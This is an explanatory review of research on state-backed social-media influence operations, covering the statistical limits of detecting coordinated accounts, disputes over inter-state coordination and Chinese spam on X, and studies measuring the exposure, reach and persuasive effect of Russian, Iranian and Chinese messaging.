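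These signals are weak. Under the distribution that Iannucci and colleagues assume, the median p-value of the group's pairs would be 0.38 at the lower limit and 0.16 at the upper limit, compared with 0.5 for independent accounts. A p-value of 0.16 would not be a reason to suspect any two accounts, yet a group of 62 accounts whose pairs had that median would be on the border of easy detection.

Below 0.41, any test's chance of a false alarm and its chance of missing the group add up to at least 0.34. "Impossible" is a slightly strong word for this, because tossing a coin gives a total of 1, so a test could still do better than guessing, though not well enough to justify accusing anyone. Between the two limits, checking every possible group of 62 accounts would in principle work above a signal of about 0.58, but there are around 10¹⁶² such groups, far too many for a computer to check. Nobody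 has established whether any test works between 0.41 and 0.58.

Combining several kinds of action should help detect coordination. If the 62 accounts coordinate equally strongly in four kinds of action, and these provide independent evidence on every pair of accounts, both limits halve, to about 0.20 and 0.82, because adding four independent scores quadruples the signal but only doubles the random variation. In general, combining M equally strong and independent kinds of action divides both limits by √M.

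Real operations rarely meet those conditions. In the 26 operations that Iannucci and colleagues studied, the pairs of accounts that could be tested had co-acted in an average of only 1.34 of the seven layers, and different parts of an operation often took part in different kinds of action. Combining layers made more operations easy to detect in theory, but the gain was smaller than the formula predicts. It also made the members harder to pick out than they were in the best single layers.

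### Results on known operations

Iannucci and colleagues tested how well their method recovered the 26 operations by comparing the accounts it flagged with the platforms' lists. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation) with recall (the share of the operation's accounts that the method flags). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a method can't score well by flagging everyone or by flagging only one obvious account. If an operation has 100 accounts and a method flags 100, of which 62 are correct, its F1 is 0.62.

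That result, from reposts of the same post under the uniform-account model, was also the best median for any single layer. The best of 20 earlier methods had a median of 0.39 on the same operations. But across all the layers, the new method's median under the uniform-account model was 0.40, hardly an improvement. The researchers also gave the method the number of operation accounts to look for, which real investigators don't have. The earlier methods had a different kind of help, so the comparison isn't exact.

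The theory of detection predicted failure well. In layers where detection was hard or impossible according to the theory, the median F1 was at most 0.04. But the researchers calculated each operation's signal from accounts that the platforms had already identified. Someone studying a new dataset can't do that, so they can use the theory to work out how strong a signal they would need, but not how strong the signal is.

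For reposts of the same post, the operations' average signal varied widely with the null model, from 3.43 under the uniform-account model to 1.61 under the account-activity model and slightly below zero under the item-virality model. In the example of 62 accounts, the operation would be easy to detect at the first value, just short of detectable at the second and impossible to detect at the third. Part of the gap comes from incomplete data. Many posts had only two sharers in the datasets, and their timing will rarely look unusual under a model that redraws the times from those same two accounts.

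The two crudest null models recovered the operations best, which is also odd, because they ignore daily habits and breaking news and so made even ordinary accounts appear somewhat synchronised. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that this result comes from how the benchmark's creators chose ordinary accounts for comparison. The creators collected at most 100 posts from each ordinary account, on dates when the operation was active, which made the same co-action look far more remarkable between two operation accounts than between two ordinary ones. The F1 of 0.62 may therefore partly reflect how the data were collected, and performance on a live platform could be worse.

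Almost every large conversation seems to contain a dense group of accounts, whether or not it has anything to do with a state. This is the most important result for anyone reading a report about a "coordinated network". Under the uniform-account model, a search that wasn't given the operation's size found a significantly dense group in 192 of 199 layers, but that group matched the operation better than a random selection of accounts would in only 143. Under the item-virality model, the figures were 184 and 84.

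### Do states coordinate with each other?

A dispute about cooperation between governments shows how much comparison accounts matter. In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets from Twitter's archive of state-linked networks. They counted retweets, replies, mentions and quotes between accounts that Twitter had linked to different states, and reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states, counting Egypt and the United Arab Emirates as one.

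The researchers gave two main reasons for thinking that these contacts between states were deliberate. For ten of the thirteen states, activity between states rose and fell on a different schedule from activity within the state's own operation. For seven of the eleven states with enough data, posts involved in contacts between states also received more likes on average than posts within an operation. But popular posts are more likely to attract strangers anyway, including people who work for another government.

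Wang and colleagues assumed their main conclusion by treating every interaction between accounts linked to different states as coordinated, which they acknowledged as a limitation. These interactions were also rare, with about 36,000 in total, or three for every 10,000 tweets.

The two case studies have plausible explanations that don't involve cooperation between governments. In the first, 56 Cuban and 62 Venezuelan accounts interacted 6,469 times, often through "teams" such as TeamGoal, whose members promoted one another. Users join such groups to gain followers, so operators from the two countries could have met there without any agreement between their governments.

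In the second case, 54 Russian and 329 Iranian accounts had interacted. Nearly 97 per cent of the interactions were retweets of the Russian accounts, most of which belonged to the Internet Research Agency. One of the central accounts was the agency's popular fake Tennessee Republican account. Iranian operators looking for divisive American posts could have found it as easily as anyone else, and they may not have known it was Russian.

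In *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025), Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues repeated the search with a comparison group of ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. For retweets and replies, they scored each user by multiplying the share of the user's retweets or replies that went to the other state's accounts by the number of those retweets or replies divided by the number of posts those accounts had published. If 10 of a user's 100 retweets were of accounts that had published 1,000 posts, the score would be 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. This keeps very active users and large operations from looking suspicious merely because of their volume of activity. They also compared accounts from different states by their shared posts, links and hashtags, the wording of their posts, and how quickly they retweeted.

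In 197 tests on pairs of states, the operations' accounts never scored significantly higher than the ordinary users. For example, accounts from Qatar and from the joint Egyptian and Emirati operation had appeared linked in the combined totals, but the p-values for their retweets and replies were 0.49 and 0.44. Ordinary users interested in the same regional dispute had evidently interacted about as much.

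This removes most of the support for the original claim, but it doesn't prove that states never cooperate. The new data lacked six of the thirteen states, including Saudi Arabia, whose accounts had started the most contacts with other states' accounts. The tests also compared whole groups of accounts, so they might have missed cooperation between a few operators in two large operations. Showing that two governments cooperated would take evidence beyond the posts themselves, such as messages, payments or shared staff.

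### Timing as a signature

Operators who move to another platform can change their names, topics and language, but they may keep the same working hours. Tian and Rizoiu tested whether those hours could help find them. They trained a program on Twitter accounts from the Internet Research Agency and on ordinary users, giving it only the time of each action and whether it was a post, a reply or a repost. They then applied it to 96 of the agency's Reddit accounts and to ordinary Reddit users, without giving it labels for either group.

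The program ranked the Russian accounts above the ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94, depending on the version. Programs that relied on what accounts wrote did worse. The best of them scored 0.98 when trained and tested on Reddit, but 0.81 when trained on Twitter and tested on Reddit. That makes sense because the agency's most successful Reddit account posted jokes and memes as well as political material.

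Most of the improvement came from the time of day, which reached 0.92 on its own in the better version. On both platforms, the Russian accounts were busiest during Moscow office hours. Posting volume did not help, because the agency's accounts posted more than ordinary users on Twitter but less on Reddit.

Posting times can reflect either the audience an operation wants to reach or the working hours of its staff. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 99 of the agency's Reddit accounts and found that activity peaked between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC. They interpreted this as an attempt to reach Americans early in the morning. Those hours are also 3 to 5 p.m. in Moscow, well within the office hours that Tian and Rizoiu describe, so the staff may simply have been posting while at work.

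Schneider and colleagues also found that patterns of action identified these accounts slightly better than their text did, with average F1 scores of 94.9 and 91.2 per cent. The gap widened to 91.4 against 74.2 per cent when the program was given only an account's first three actions. The agency's accounts often began by creating several threads in quick succession, whereas new users more commonly replied to other people.

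However, timing is a poor guide to which operation runs an account. Tian and Rizoiu's program ranked the agency's Reddit accounts almost as well when they trained it on the posting hours of an Iranian operation, whose working day overlaps with Moscow's. Their models of the order and pace of actions separated every state operation on Twitter from ordinary users, but often ranked another state's accounts above those of the operation they were trained on. The models could tell two operations apart when trained on labelled accounts from both, but that is little help in identifying a new operation.

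Ordinary people also post during office hours. When Tian and Rizoiu set the threshold to flag 5 per cent of ordinary Reddit users, one version of their method caught 68 per cent of the Russian accounts. If 10 of every 10,000 users worked for the agency, it would flag about 7 of them along with 500 innocent people. The same threshold flagged 99 per cent of ordinary Twitter users, so researchers would have to set a new one for each platform. The ordinary Twitter accounts used for training were also mainly Western and English-speaking. A marketing assistant in Istanbul or Nairobi, which share Moscow's time zone, might look more like a Russian operator than an American student would.

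Detectors trained on one state's accounts can lose accuracy on another's, even on the same platform. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested detectors that relied on the text of posts and how they spread. Their average F1 was between 0.84 and 0.92 when they were trained and tested on the same state's accounts, but between 0.52 and 0.55 when they were tested on another state's. Operators also adapt to detection, so a detector that worked well on past operations may not work as well on the next one.

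### Chinese-language accounts on Japanese-language X

Even clear coordination may have nothing to do with politics. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) examined accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese but whose posts X had classified as Japanese. After removing emoji, links and other small differences, they looked for texts that more than three accounts had posted and that at least one account had posted more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts.

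Between May 2024 and March 2026, 734,173 accounts met this test, about 69 per cent of the Chinese-language accounts in the data. They published about 495 million posts, and 0.038 per cent of these were political claims. Much of the rest was offers of easy money, compliments, remarks about food or the weather, and phrases with no discernible message. Half of the accounts were active for less than about two days.

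The evidence that these accounts were coordinated looks sound. X had suspended 96.79 per cent of them, compared with 22 per cent of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts, although it didn't publish its reasons. Over a single month, the same test flagged 63 per cent of Chinese-language accounts but only 10.7 per cent of Japanese-language ones, so this kind of repetition isn't simply normal on X. The political share is less exact, because a language model sorted the posts and often disagreed with human coders, but using the human coders' labels would have changed it only to 0.035 per cent.

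The accounts' busiest periods don't seem to have followed political events either. One surge began on 13 November 2024, two days after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. If the aim had been to bury news of the attack, the posts should have contained words people would search for, but only 3 of the 207,534 posts with text did. Words connected with X's payments to users were seven times as common in these posts as in other Chinese-language posts, and on 8 November X had begun paying users for engagement instead of advertising views. That fits a commercial motive, but activity by other Chinese-language users also jumped, so a change in how X classified languages may have caused some of the increase.

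This is evidence against deliberate flooding in one case, but it doesn't refute Bier's broader claim that the Chinese government fills X's search results with pornography during unrest. The study covered only posts that X had classified as Japanese, and the results of Chinese-language searches may be quite different.

Nearly all the posts from 734,000 coordinated Chinese accounts appear to have been spam, so a headline giving only the number of accounts would wrongly suggest a vast propaganda campaign. Most reactions to the accounts' biggest posts came from other coordinated accounts. Posts with explicit sexual or illegal-trade vocabulary did best among outsiders, who supplied up to about 40 per cent of the reactions to them.

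Even so, 0.038 per cent of 495 million is almost 190,000 political posts, enough to hide a small state operation. The method would also miss operators who wrote mainly in Japanese, or who used a chatbot to word every post differently.

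## How many people see the posts, and whether their opinions differ

Identifying every account in a network doesn't show whether anyone read its posts. To find out, researchers usually start with the counts that platforms publish, which measure several different things.

| Count | What it measures | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | How much the operators published | Reposts and filler add to the total |
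| Followers | How many accounts might see a post | Operators can buy followers, trade them, or take over an account that already has them |
| Engagements | Likes, replies and reposts | A network can like its own posts, and angry replies count too |
| Views | How often a post appeared on a screen | One person can count several times, and software can add views |
| People exposed | How many different people had the post in their feeds | Outsiders can only estimate it, usually from who follows whom |

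The first four are cheap to fake. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) describes Chinese vendors who sold X accounts for less than fifty cents each, and others who sold followers, likes and reposts. Fake engagement is also hard to subtract afterwards, because it can attract real engagement. If a platform's software shows a post to more people because 500 fake accounts liked it, the extra views are real, and some of those viewers may like it too. Nobody outside the platform can tell which of the real likes the post would have received anyway.

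Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Paths to Influence*, argue that researchers should measure an idea's share of what the relevant people view, not how many messages promote it. A post about a Wisconsin Senate race may have 50,000 views even if no Wisconsin voter has seen it. Platforms rarely publish data that come close to measuring this share.

### Six networks before the 2022 midterms

Averages can also mislead. In the six networks linked to China and Iran that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterms, 592,333 of 705,864 tweets had no likes, while one drew 31,303 engagements. In *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, DiResta, Cryst and colleagues gave total likes for only two of the networks, which together had about 1.85 million. Even if the other four had none, the average across all six would be 2.6 likes per tweet, although most tweets had none. In a network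 of 1,000 posts, a single post with 31,303 engagements would bring the average to 31 per post even if the other 999 had none.

One of the two networks, linked to Iran, had 16 accounts, most of which posed as left-leaning Americans, and averaged 55 likes per tweet. The other, linked to China and mostly right-leaning, published ten times as many tweets but averaged fewer than two likes each.

Much of the Iranian network's success came from one account, @AliciaSmith987, which had 24,319 followers and several dozen tweets with more than 5,000 engagements each. Its most-liked tweet, about President Zelensky turning down asylum, had 29,120 likes. Another popular tweet compared Trump's America to a Stephen King horror story. Many real Americans were posting similar things, so the likes are evidence that the account had an audience, but not that it persuaded anyone to adopt an Iranian point of view.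 Its follower count is also a poor measure of interest in its posts, because the account belonged to a community whose members followed each other back to increase their follower counts.

The finding that 84 per cent of tweets had no likes probably overstates how often people ignored what the operators wrote. When someone likes a retweet, Twitter credits the like to the original post, so retweets normally have no likes of their own. These networks retweeted heavily. One Chinese-linked account retweeted more than 300 times a day, and its network retweeted a single author, Lolly Daskal, 12,396 times. A fairer figure would cover only original tweets, but DiResta and colleagues did not publish one.

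### Rating how far an operation spreads

Investigators who can't count readers can still record where a story spread. Nimmo designed *The Breakout Scale* so that investigators could apply it as soon as they found an operation, using evidence that others could check. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the scale.

One of the midterm networks would get a high rating despite its small audience. Its main account, 10Votes81, was linked to Iran and posed as a progressive campaign group. It had 2,244 followers, and its best tweet drew 612 engagements. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, and several politicians, including the Senate candidate John Fetterman, thanked it for its support. A local NBC station in Washington also quoted one of its tweets. By Nimmo's definitions, the press coverage would probably put it in Category Four, and the politicians' attention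 arguably in Five. @AliciaSmith987 had a far bigger audience but might not rate above Category Two, which covers operations that reach several communities on one platform or one community on several.

The scale can still give an early warning, because a journalist or candidate who repeats a story can bring it to many more people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits for others. Harassment, for example, doesn't need a wide audience. Taken literally, the scale would put any call for violence in Category Six, the highest, even if nobody read it.

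### Reach in 2025 and 2026

The latest figures for different states count such different things that they can't support a ranking.

| State | Figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 896 million views for about 150 official accounts in the first 50 days of the 2026 war | Includes repeat views, and the war itself drew attention |
| United States | More than 67 million views on X for Pentagon-linked news outlets | A Spanish account had over 56 million of them, and advertising probably supplied many |
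| Russia | From 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch written with ChatGPT | Only six accounts, with very different followings |
| China | No engagement for at least 59 accounts that posted about US data centres | X suspended the accounts early, and people can read posts without reacting |
| Israel | No figure for the influencers in the 2025 campaign | Their names are not public |

Iran's posts averaged about 22,000 views, but that average may be as unrepresentative as the midterm networks' likes. A German comedian's parody brought one Iranian embassy 8.8 million views, equal to about 1 per cent of the total for some 40,000 posts. The American total is smaller for English alone, because all the accounts other than the Spanish-language one had at most about 11 million views between them. None of these figures estimates how many different people saw the posts.

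### Russian tweets in Americans' feeds

Estimating how many people see the posts requires a sample of people and a record of what appeared in their feeds. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) uses both for the 2016 US election. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in three waves between April and late October, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected the tweets and retweets of every account these people followed, about 1.2 billion, and searched them for posts from accounts that Twitter later linked to foreign campaigns, mainly the Internet Research Agency.

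About 63 per cent of the respondents had at least one of the agency's tweets in their feeds. If the same share held across some 51 million American Twitter users, 32 million people could have been exposed. But 1 per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. The published totals imply that about 15 people had roughly 30,000 Russian tweets each in their feeds over eight months, while the least exposed 90 per cent had about ten each.

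In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian tweets a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. The median number of Russian tweets was zero. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so most of the tweets went to people who probably already supported Trump. Most appeared in feeds because ordinary users retweeted them, not because respondents followed the Russian accounts.

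Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers in April and October. The questions covered eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border and a ban on Muslims entering the country. They also covered general ideology and how far apart people thought the candidates were. People with more Russian tweets in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart.

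A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that a study was too small, so Eady and colleagues also tested how large a relationship their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they ruled out one larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, that would be 6 points. The data therefore rule out large changes in opinion but not small ones, which are typical of political advertising. Eady and colleagues cite a field experiment in which targeted advertisements moved views on issues by about 0.01 standard deviations.

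They estimated that exposure changed voting support for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. They compared this with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they called his closest, although his margin in Michigan was smaller, at about 0.2 points. Wisconsin is still a sensible benchmark, because Clinton needed Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania to win the election.

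The comparison needs two corrections. A voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a net switch of about 0.39 per cent of voters, well inside the interval, could have produced Trump's lead in Wisconsin. However, the survey covered only Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults. If 0.78 per cent of them had switched to Trump, nobody else had changed their vote, and Twitter users had voted at the same rate as everyone else, the margin would have moved by about 0.3 points, too little to decide Wisconsin. These tweets are therefore unlikely to have decided the election, provided that the study's estimates reflect cause and effect, which Eady and colleagues say they can't establish with confidence.

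### People who interacted with the accounts

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied a later period and measured contact more directly. They used surveys from October and November 2017 of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter gave them the identities of 4,256 agency accounts. They counted following these accounts and liking or retweeting their posts as interactions, along with indirect contact, such as a friend mentioning one of the accounts.

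About 19 per cent of the sample had interacted with the agency's accounts at some point. The main analysis compared 44 people who first did so between the two surveys with 1,106 who had not. Bail and colleagues measured six outcomes:

- how warmly people felt about the other party
- how they would feel about having its supporters as relatives, friends or colleagues
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
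- their views on ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

The researchers found no significant effect on any of them. People whose Twitter networks were already the most one-sided had been the most likely to interact with the Russian accounts. Even among users who interacted with the accounts, those interactions made up on average only 0.1 per cent of their likes, mentions and retweets.

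The main analysis by Bail and colleagues had only 44 people in the exposed group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. By a standard rule of thumb, a simple comparison of groups this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is about forty times the effect of the advertisements that Eady and colleagues cite. The statistical model that Bail and colleagues used may have been somewhat more sensitive, but it could not have reliably detected an effect as small as that of the advertisements.

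They partly answered this objection by extending the period to cover February 2016 to April 2018, which raised the number of exposed people to 213. They also looked separately at people with at least two interactions and at those with at least three. None of these groups became noticeably more polarised, but the only outcome available for the longer period was a five-point question on ideology, which might miss someone who remained "conservative" but came to dislike Democrats more.

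### What these studies could have missed

Both studies cover only Twitter. The journalist Jack Holmes objected to Eady and colleagues' study on the grounds that Facebook had been the focus of the 2016 campaigns, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. He said that studying Twitter was "like studying a minor stream to learn about the Mississippi River". Eady and colleagues, however, had estimated that the campaign reached similar shares of users on the two platforms. Facebook estimated that the campaign could have reached 126 million people there over two years, nearly four times Eady and colleagues' figure for Twitter, but about 3.5 times as many Americans used Facebook. Twitter was therefore not a minor part of the campaign. Its effects could still have differed from Facebook's, and neither study shows what happened in Facebook groups such as "Secured Borders".

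Eady and colleagues also could not tell which tweets people saw. A person who followed 2,000 accounts would have missed most of their posts. This kind of error usually makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. The results stayed the same when the researchers measured exposure in two other ways, but both also relied on which accounts people followed, so the problem remains. Bail and colleagues addressed it better by looking separately at people who liked or retweeted posts, since those people had very probably seen them. They still found no effect on ideology.

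Exposure wasn't random either. Both studies measure changes in people's views, which allows for stable differences between people, such as long-standing party loyalty. But a committed Trump supporter can hardly become more likely to vote for him. The results are therefore little evidence of how the same tweets would have affected undecided voters, who saw few of them.

Both studies would also miss most indirect effects. Donald Trump Jr. and Kellyanne Conway, Trump's campaign manager, posted material from the agency's fake Tennessee Republican account. If a television programme then discussed a claim from those posts, its viewers could hear it even if no Russian tweet appeared in their feeds.

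Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, tried to detect such effects by studying days when the agency's staff were likely to be off work. The agency posted 35 per cent fewer English tweets on Russian public holidays. On those days, the Republicans' implied chance of winning the 2016 election fell by about one percentage point on PredictIt, a betting market open only to Americans, and the Democrats' rose by about the same amount.

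The idea is clever, because there is no obvious reason for an American betting market to react to Russia Day. But the analysis of odds rests on only 15 holidays, and some of them coincided with major American news. In 2016, Nevada Republicans held their caucuses on 23 February, several states held primaries on 8 March, and a gunman killed 49 people in Orlando on 12 June. With so few holidays, a few coincidences could produce the pattern. Almond and colleagues found no similar effect on the odds for 2020, though their data covered only eight holidays, very early in that campaign. They also declined to estimate the effect of the tweets alone, since staff on holiday would have been away from Facebook and Instagram too. Another limitation is that betting odds measure bettors' expectations rather than votes.

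Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been "convincing Americans that its campaign was successful", and so weakening trust in elections. They didn't test this, but the possibility is a good reason not to exaggerate what a foreign operation has achieved. It is just as wrong to treat their findings as proof that Russian interference was a myth, as the journalist Glenn Greenwald did, because the study covers tweets and its conclusions don't extend to hacked emails.

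### Raising and burying topics

An operation can also change what people notice without changing their opinions. The Internet Research Agency ran at least 55 accounts that posed as news feeds, mostly for particular American cities. Linvill and Warren report that these accounts posted almost only real news, but chose stories about danger, especially to minorities, far more often than the local outlets they copied. Readers might come to see their city as more dangerous without changing their answers to any of the questions that Eady and colleagues analysed. Bail and colleagues say they could not measure effects on how important people consider an issue.

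Linvill and Warren treat influence as a contest for attention. In their model, each idea on a topic has a certain strength, and its *prominence* is its share of the total:

prominence of an idea = its strength ÷ the combined strength of all the ideas

Suppose five ideas each have a strength of 1, so each has a prominence of 20 per cent (1 ÷ 5). Operators who double the strength of one idea raise its prominence to 33 per cent (2 ÷ 6). They can instead cut its prominence to 11 per cent by halving its strength (0.5 ÷ 4.5) or by doubling the strength of each of the other four (1 ÷ 9).

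Drowning the idea out this way takes a total change in strength of 4, compared with 0.5 for attacking it directly. Under the model's assumptions, though, strengthening an idea is usually easier than weakening one. Ignoring diminishing returns, drowning the idea out takes less effort than attacking it if the same effort can add more than eight times as much strength as it can remove.

Linvill and Warren illustrate the four possible tactics with real operations. The Internet Research Agency directly promoted divisive ideas through accounts that posed as Americans. In March 2022, when the invasion of Ukraine had produced little good news for Russia, accounts linked to Russia attacked the competing story instead. They shared "fact-checks" of supposed Ukrainian fakes, but the people who made the fact-checks had also made the fakes.

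The other two cases concern China. Before the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, activists used the hashtag #GenocideGames to discuss the treatment of the Uyghurs. Accounts linked to China then posted tens of thousands of tweets with the same hashtag, many of them about unrelated subjects, which made the activists' posts harder to find. When the virologist Li-Meng Yan claimed that a Chinese laboratory had created Covid-19, accounts linked to China promoted a rival subject by calling her claim anti-Asian racism and using the hashtag #StopAsianHate.

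The model predicts that operators will use their most convincing accounts to promote an important idea, and cheaper ones for most other purposes. Flooding a hashtag, for example, doesn't require the good English that an account needs to pass as an American voter. The prediction would help explain why the Russian agency developed detailed personas while Spamouflage often relied on crude ones.

These cases don't test the model, because Linvill and Warren chose them to illustrate it. A test would require knowing how prominent each idea would have been without the operation. Online pressure can also be hard to separate from other kinds. In 2019, thousands of Chinese-linked accounts attacked Daryl Morey, the general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, after he tweeted support for protesters in Hong Kong. He apologised, but the team also had a lot of business to lose in China.

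### Spam in X's search results

The most disputed case of burying a topic began in November 2022, when a fire in Urumqi killed ten people and set off protests across China against Covid restrictions. People who searched Twitter for Chinese city names found page after page of advertisements for escorts and gambling. According to an analysis cited in Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China*, suspected spam accounts at one point supplied more than 95 per cent of the latest search results for "Beijing" in Chinese.

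Many observers suspected the Chinese government of hiding news of the protests. WYSU's *Twitter bots surfaced during Chinese protests. Who's behind them remains a mystery* (2022), an NPR story, treated the question as unresolved. Mengyu Dong, a researcher at Stanford, said that similar advertisements had existed for years but had become much more frequent that weekend, and that many came from long-dormant accounts. This fits a deliberate campaign, but it could also fit spammers choosing search terms that had suddenly become popular.

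DFRLab concluded that the spam was probably commercial and had buried the protests by coincidence. Its researchers examined a similar flood in May 2024, when Chinese-language users searching for "Australia" after news of a Chinese spy there found mostly spam. They traced the advertisements to gambling sites that appeared to be operating. No account promoted both betting and sexual services, which suggested that several separate businesses were involved. The same kind of spam took over searches for "Europe" during that summer's European football championship, when Beijing had no obvious reason to hide anything. Because nearly all of this evidence dates from 2024, it shows that ordinary spam can bury political news but doesn't establish that it did so in 2022.

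X took the opposite view in January 2026, when Nikita Bier, then its head of product, blamed the Chinese government for such spam. Domino Theory's *X Says China Floods Site With Porn to Drown Out Unrest* quotes Bier as saying that the aim was to stop citizens "from finding out real-time information". He attributed to China 5 to 10 million accounts registered before he tightened sign-ups. X can see records that DFRLab can't, so the claim deserves some weight. But The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* points out that Bier made it in a reply to users and that X didn't explain how it had arrived at the estimate.

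A pool of 5 million accounts would be far larger than the stock of any one vendor that DFRLab describes. The seller whose records it examined had about 44,000 accounts in May 2024, so it would take more than a hundred such sellers to supply the pool. A government could afford the accounts, which would cost $2.5 million at fifty cents each.

The government and the spammers may also buy accounts from the same vendors. When a network sent death threats to Vicky Xu, a journalist who had reported on forced labour in Xinjiang, several of its accounts posted a link to a Chinese account vendor, apparently by mistake. DFRLab thought the campaign was probably state-backed. If the government and the spammers do share vendors, knowing where an account came from would not be enough to tell whether a government or a gambling site was using it.

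X could help show whether these accounts are commercial spam or a censorship campaign by publishing how much they posted on ordinary days and during protests. Commercial spammers should target any popular search term, including football, while a censorship campaign should concentrate on the places and words protesters use.

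## Randomised experiments with real state messages

The surveys of Americans with Russian tweets in their feeds could not fully separate the effect of the tweets from what people already believed. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees a message, so with enough participants the groups are alike on average in everything else. If their opinions then differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause. These experiments don't test whether a real operation could find an audience, because the researchers supply one.

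### Friendly and hostile posts

In May 2020, researchers gave 2,319 residents of India one of three sets of five tweets to read. The friendly set came from China's ambassador to India and the Chinese foreign ministry, and included news of pandemic donations to the Indian Red Cross and the World Health Organization. The hostile set came from the ministry and its combative spokesman Zhao Lijian, and portrayed the United States as a threat to world peace. The tweets in both sets were genuine. The third set, used for comparison, was about entertainment. The participants then rated statements about China's government, people and handling of Covid-19, and about India's policy towards China.

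The friendly tweets improved most of these opinions by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread. That would move someone in the middle of the range past about 4 per cent of the other respondents. This gain is small, but posting five tweets costs an ambassador almost nothing. The attacks had almost no effect on opinions of either China or the United States.

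On the night of 15 June, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on the disputed border and at least 20 Indians died. The researchers repeated the experiment with another 2,358 people, starting about two days after the news broke. To their surprise, the friendly tweets worked about as well as before. The attack tweets now lowered opinions of the Chinese people and raised opinions of Americans, the reverse of what the diplomats presumably wanted.

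The researchers had not planned the before-and-after comparison, so the evidence of a backlash is more tentative than the main result. The gain in support for cooperating with China is also uncertain, because it lost statistical significance when they combined the answers separately for each wave. The participants were mostly under 40 and took the survey in English, so they represent Indian Twitter users fairly well but Indians in general poorly.

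A later experiment found a backlash in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, without a border clash. Zhou, Kobayashi and Seki (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of China’s “Wolf Warrior Diplomacy” in East Asia*, report "modest but statistically detectable declines" in several opinions of China. According to Waseda University's *Impact of China’s “Wolf Warrior Diplomacy” on Public Opinion in East Asia* (2026), more than 6,000 people saw either five neutral posts about China or five that praised China while criticising the United States, all resembling real diplomatic messages. The decline was largest in South Korea, where trust in the Chinese government also fell.

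Views of the United States worsened in only a few cases, and support for democratic values hardly changed. Participants were reluctant to share the aggressive posts. Since each aggressive set combined boasting about China with attacks on its rival, the experiment can't show which of the two put people off.

Americans seem to react much as Indians did before the clash. *Does Authoritarian Public Diplomacy Work?*, a dissertation at the University of California, Merced, tested tweets by Chinese diplomats and state media on Americans. The diplomats' positive tweets about China improved opinions of the country, but their attacks on the United States had little effect, and the state media tweets didn't work.

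None of these studies found that attacking the United States made people like China more. Diplomats may have other reasons to do it, such as pleasing their superiors, responding to pressure from nationalists at home or getting coverage in the foreign press. An experiment that measures only readers' opinions of China can't show whether a post achieved any of these aims.

### Government videos in 19 countries

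The largest effects come from videos. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested real messages from the Chinese and American governments' foreign media in 19 countries on six continents. The following details are from a team member's article in The Diplomat, *China’s Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (2024). In 2022, the researchers surveyed 6,276 people in local languages. One group watched two Chinese videos, another two American ones, and a third one of each. The comparison group watched two nature videos.

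The Chinese videos presented the government as responsive and competent, covering poverty reduction, infrastructure and the early response to Covid-19. The American videos emphasised civil liberties, diversity and entrepreneurship. The researchers chose both sets of videos after analysing more than 20,000 items from the two countries' outlets.

| What people watched | Preferred China's political model to America's | Preferred China's economic model to America's |
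|---|---|---|
| Two nature videos | 16% | 30% |
| Two Chinese videos | 54% | 58% |
| One Chinese and one American video | 32% | 40% |

If preferences follow a bell curve, a rise from 16 to 54 per cent means that the average person moved by about 1.1 standard deviations, roughly ten times the effect of the friendly tweets in India. The movement may have been smaller if many people started with only a slight preference for the American model. According to Mattingly and colleagues, the average respondent went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one, so a modest change of mind could change which model someone preferred.

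Many participants also knew little about China that they could use to judge the videos. Mazzocco (2023), in *Chinese State Media Abroad*, notes that 43 per cent of the comparison group thought China had a democratic political system and 48 per cent thought its citizens had a right to free speech. Two polished videos can quickly change such a person's impression of China. The change may not last, and the survey could not test this because participants gave their opinions straight after the viewing.

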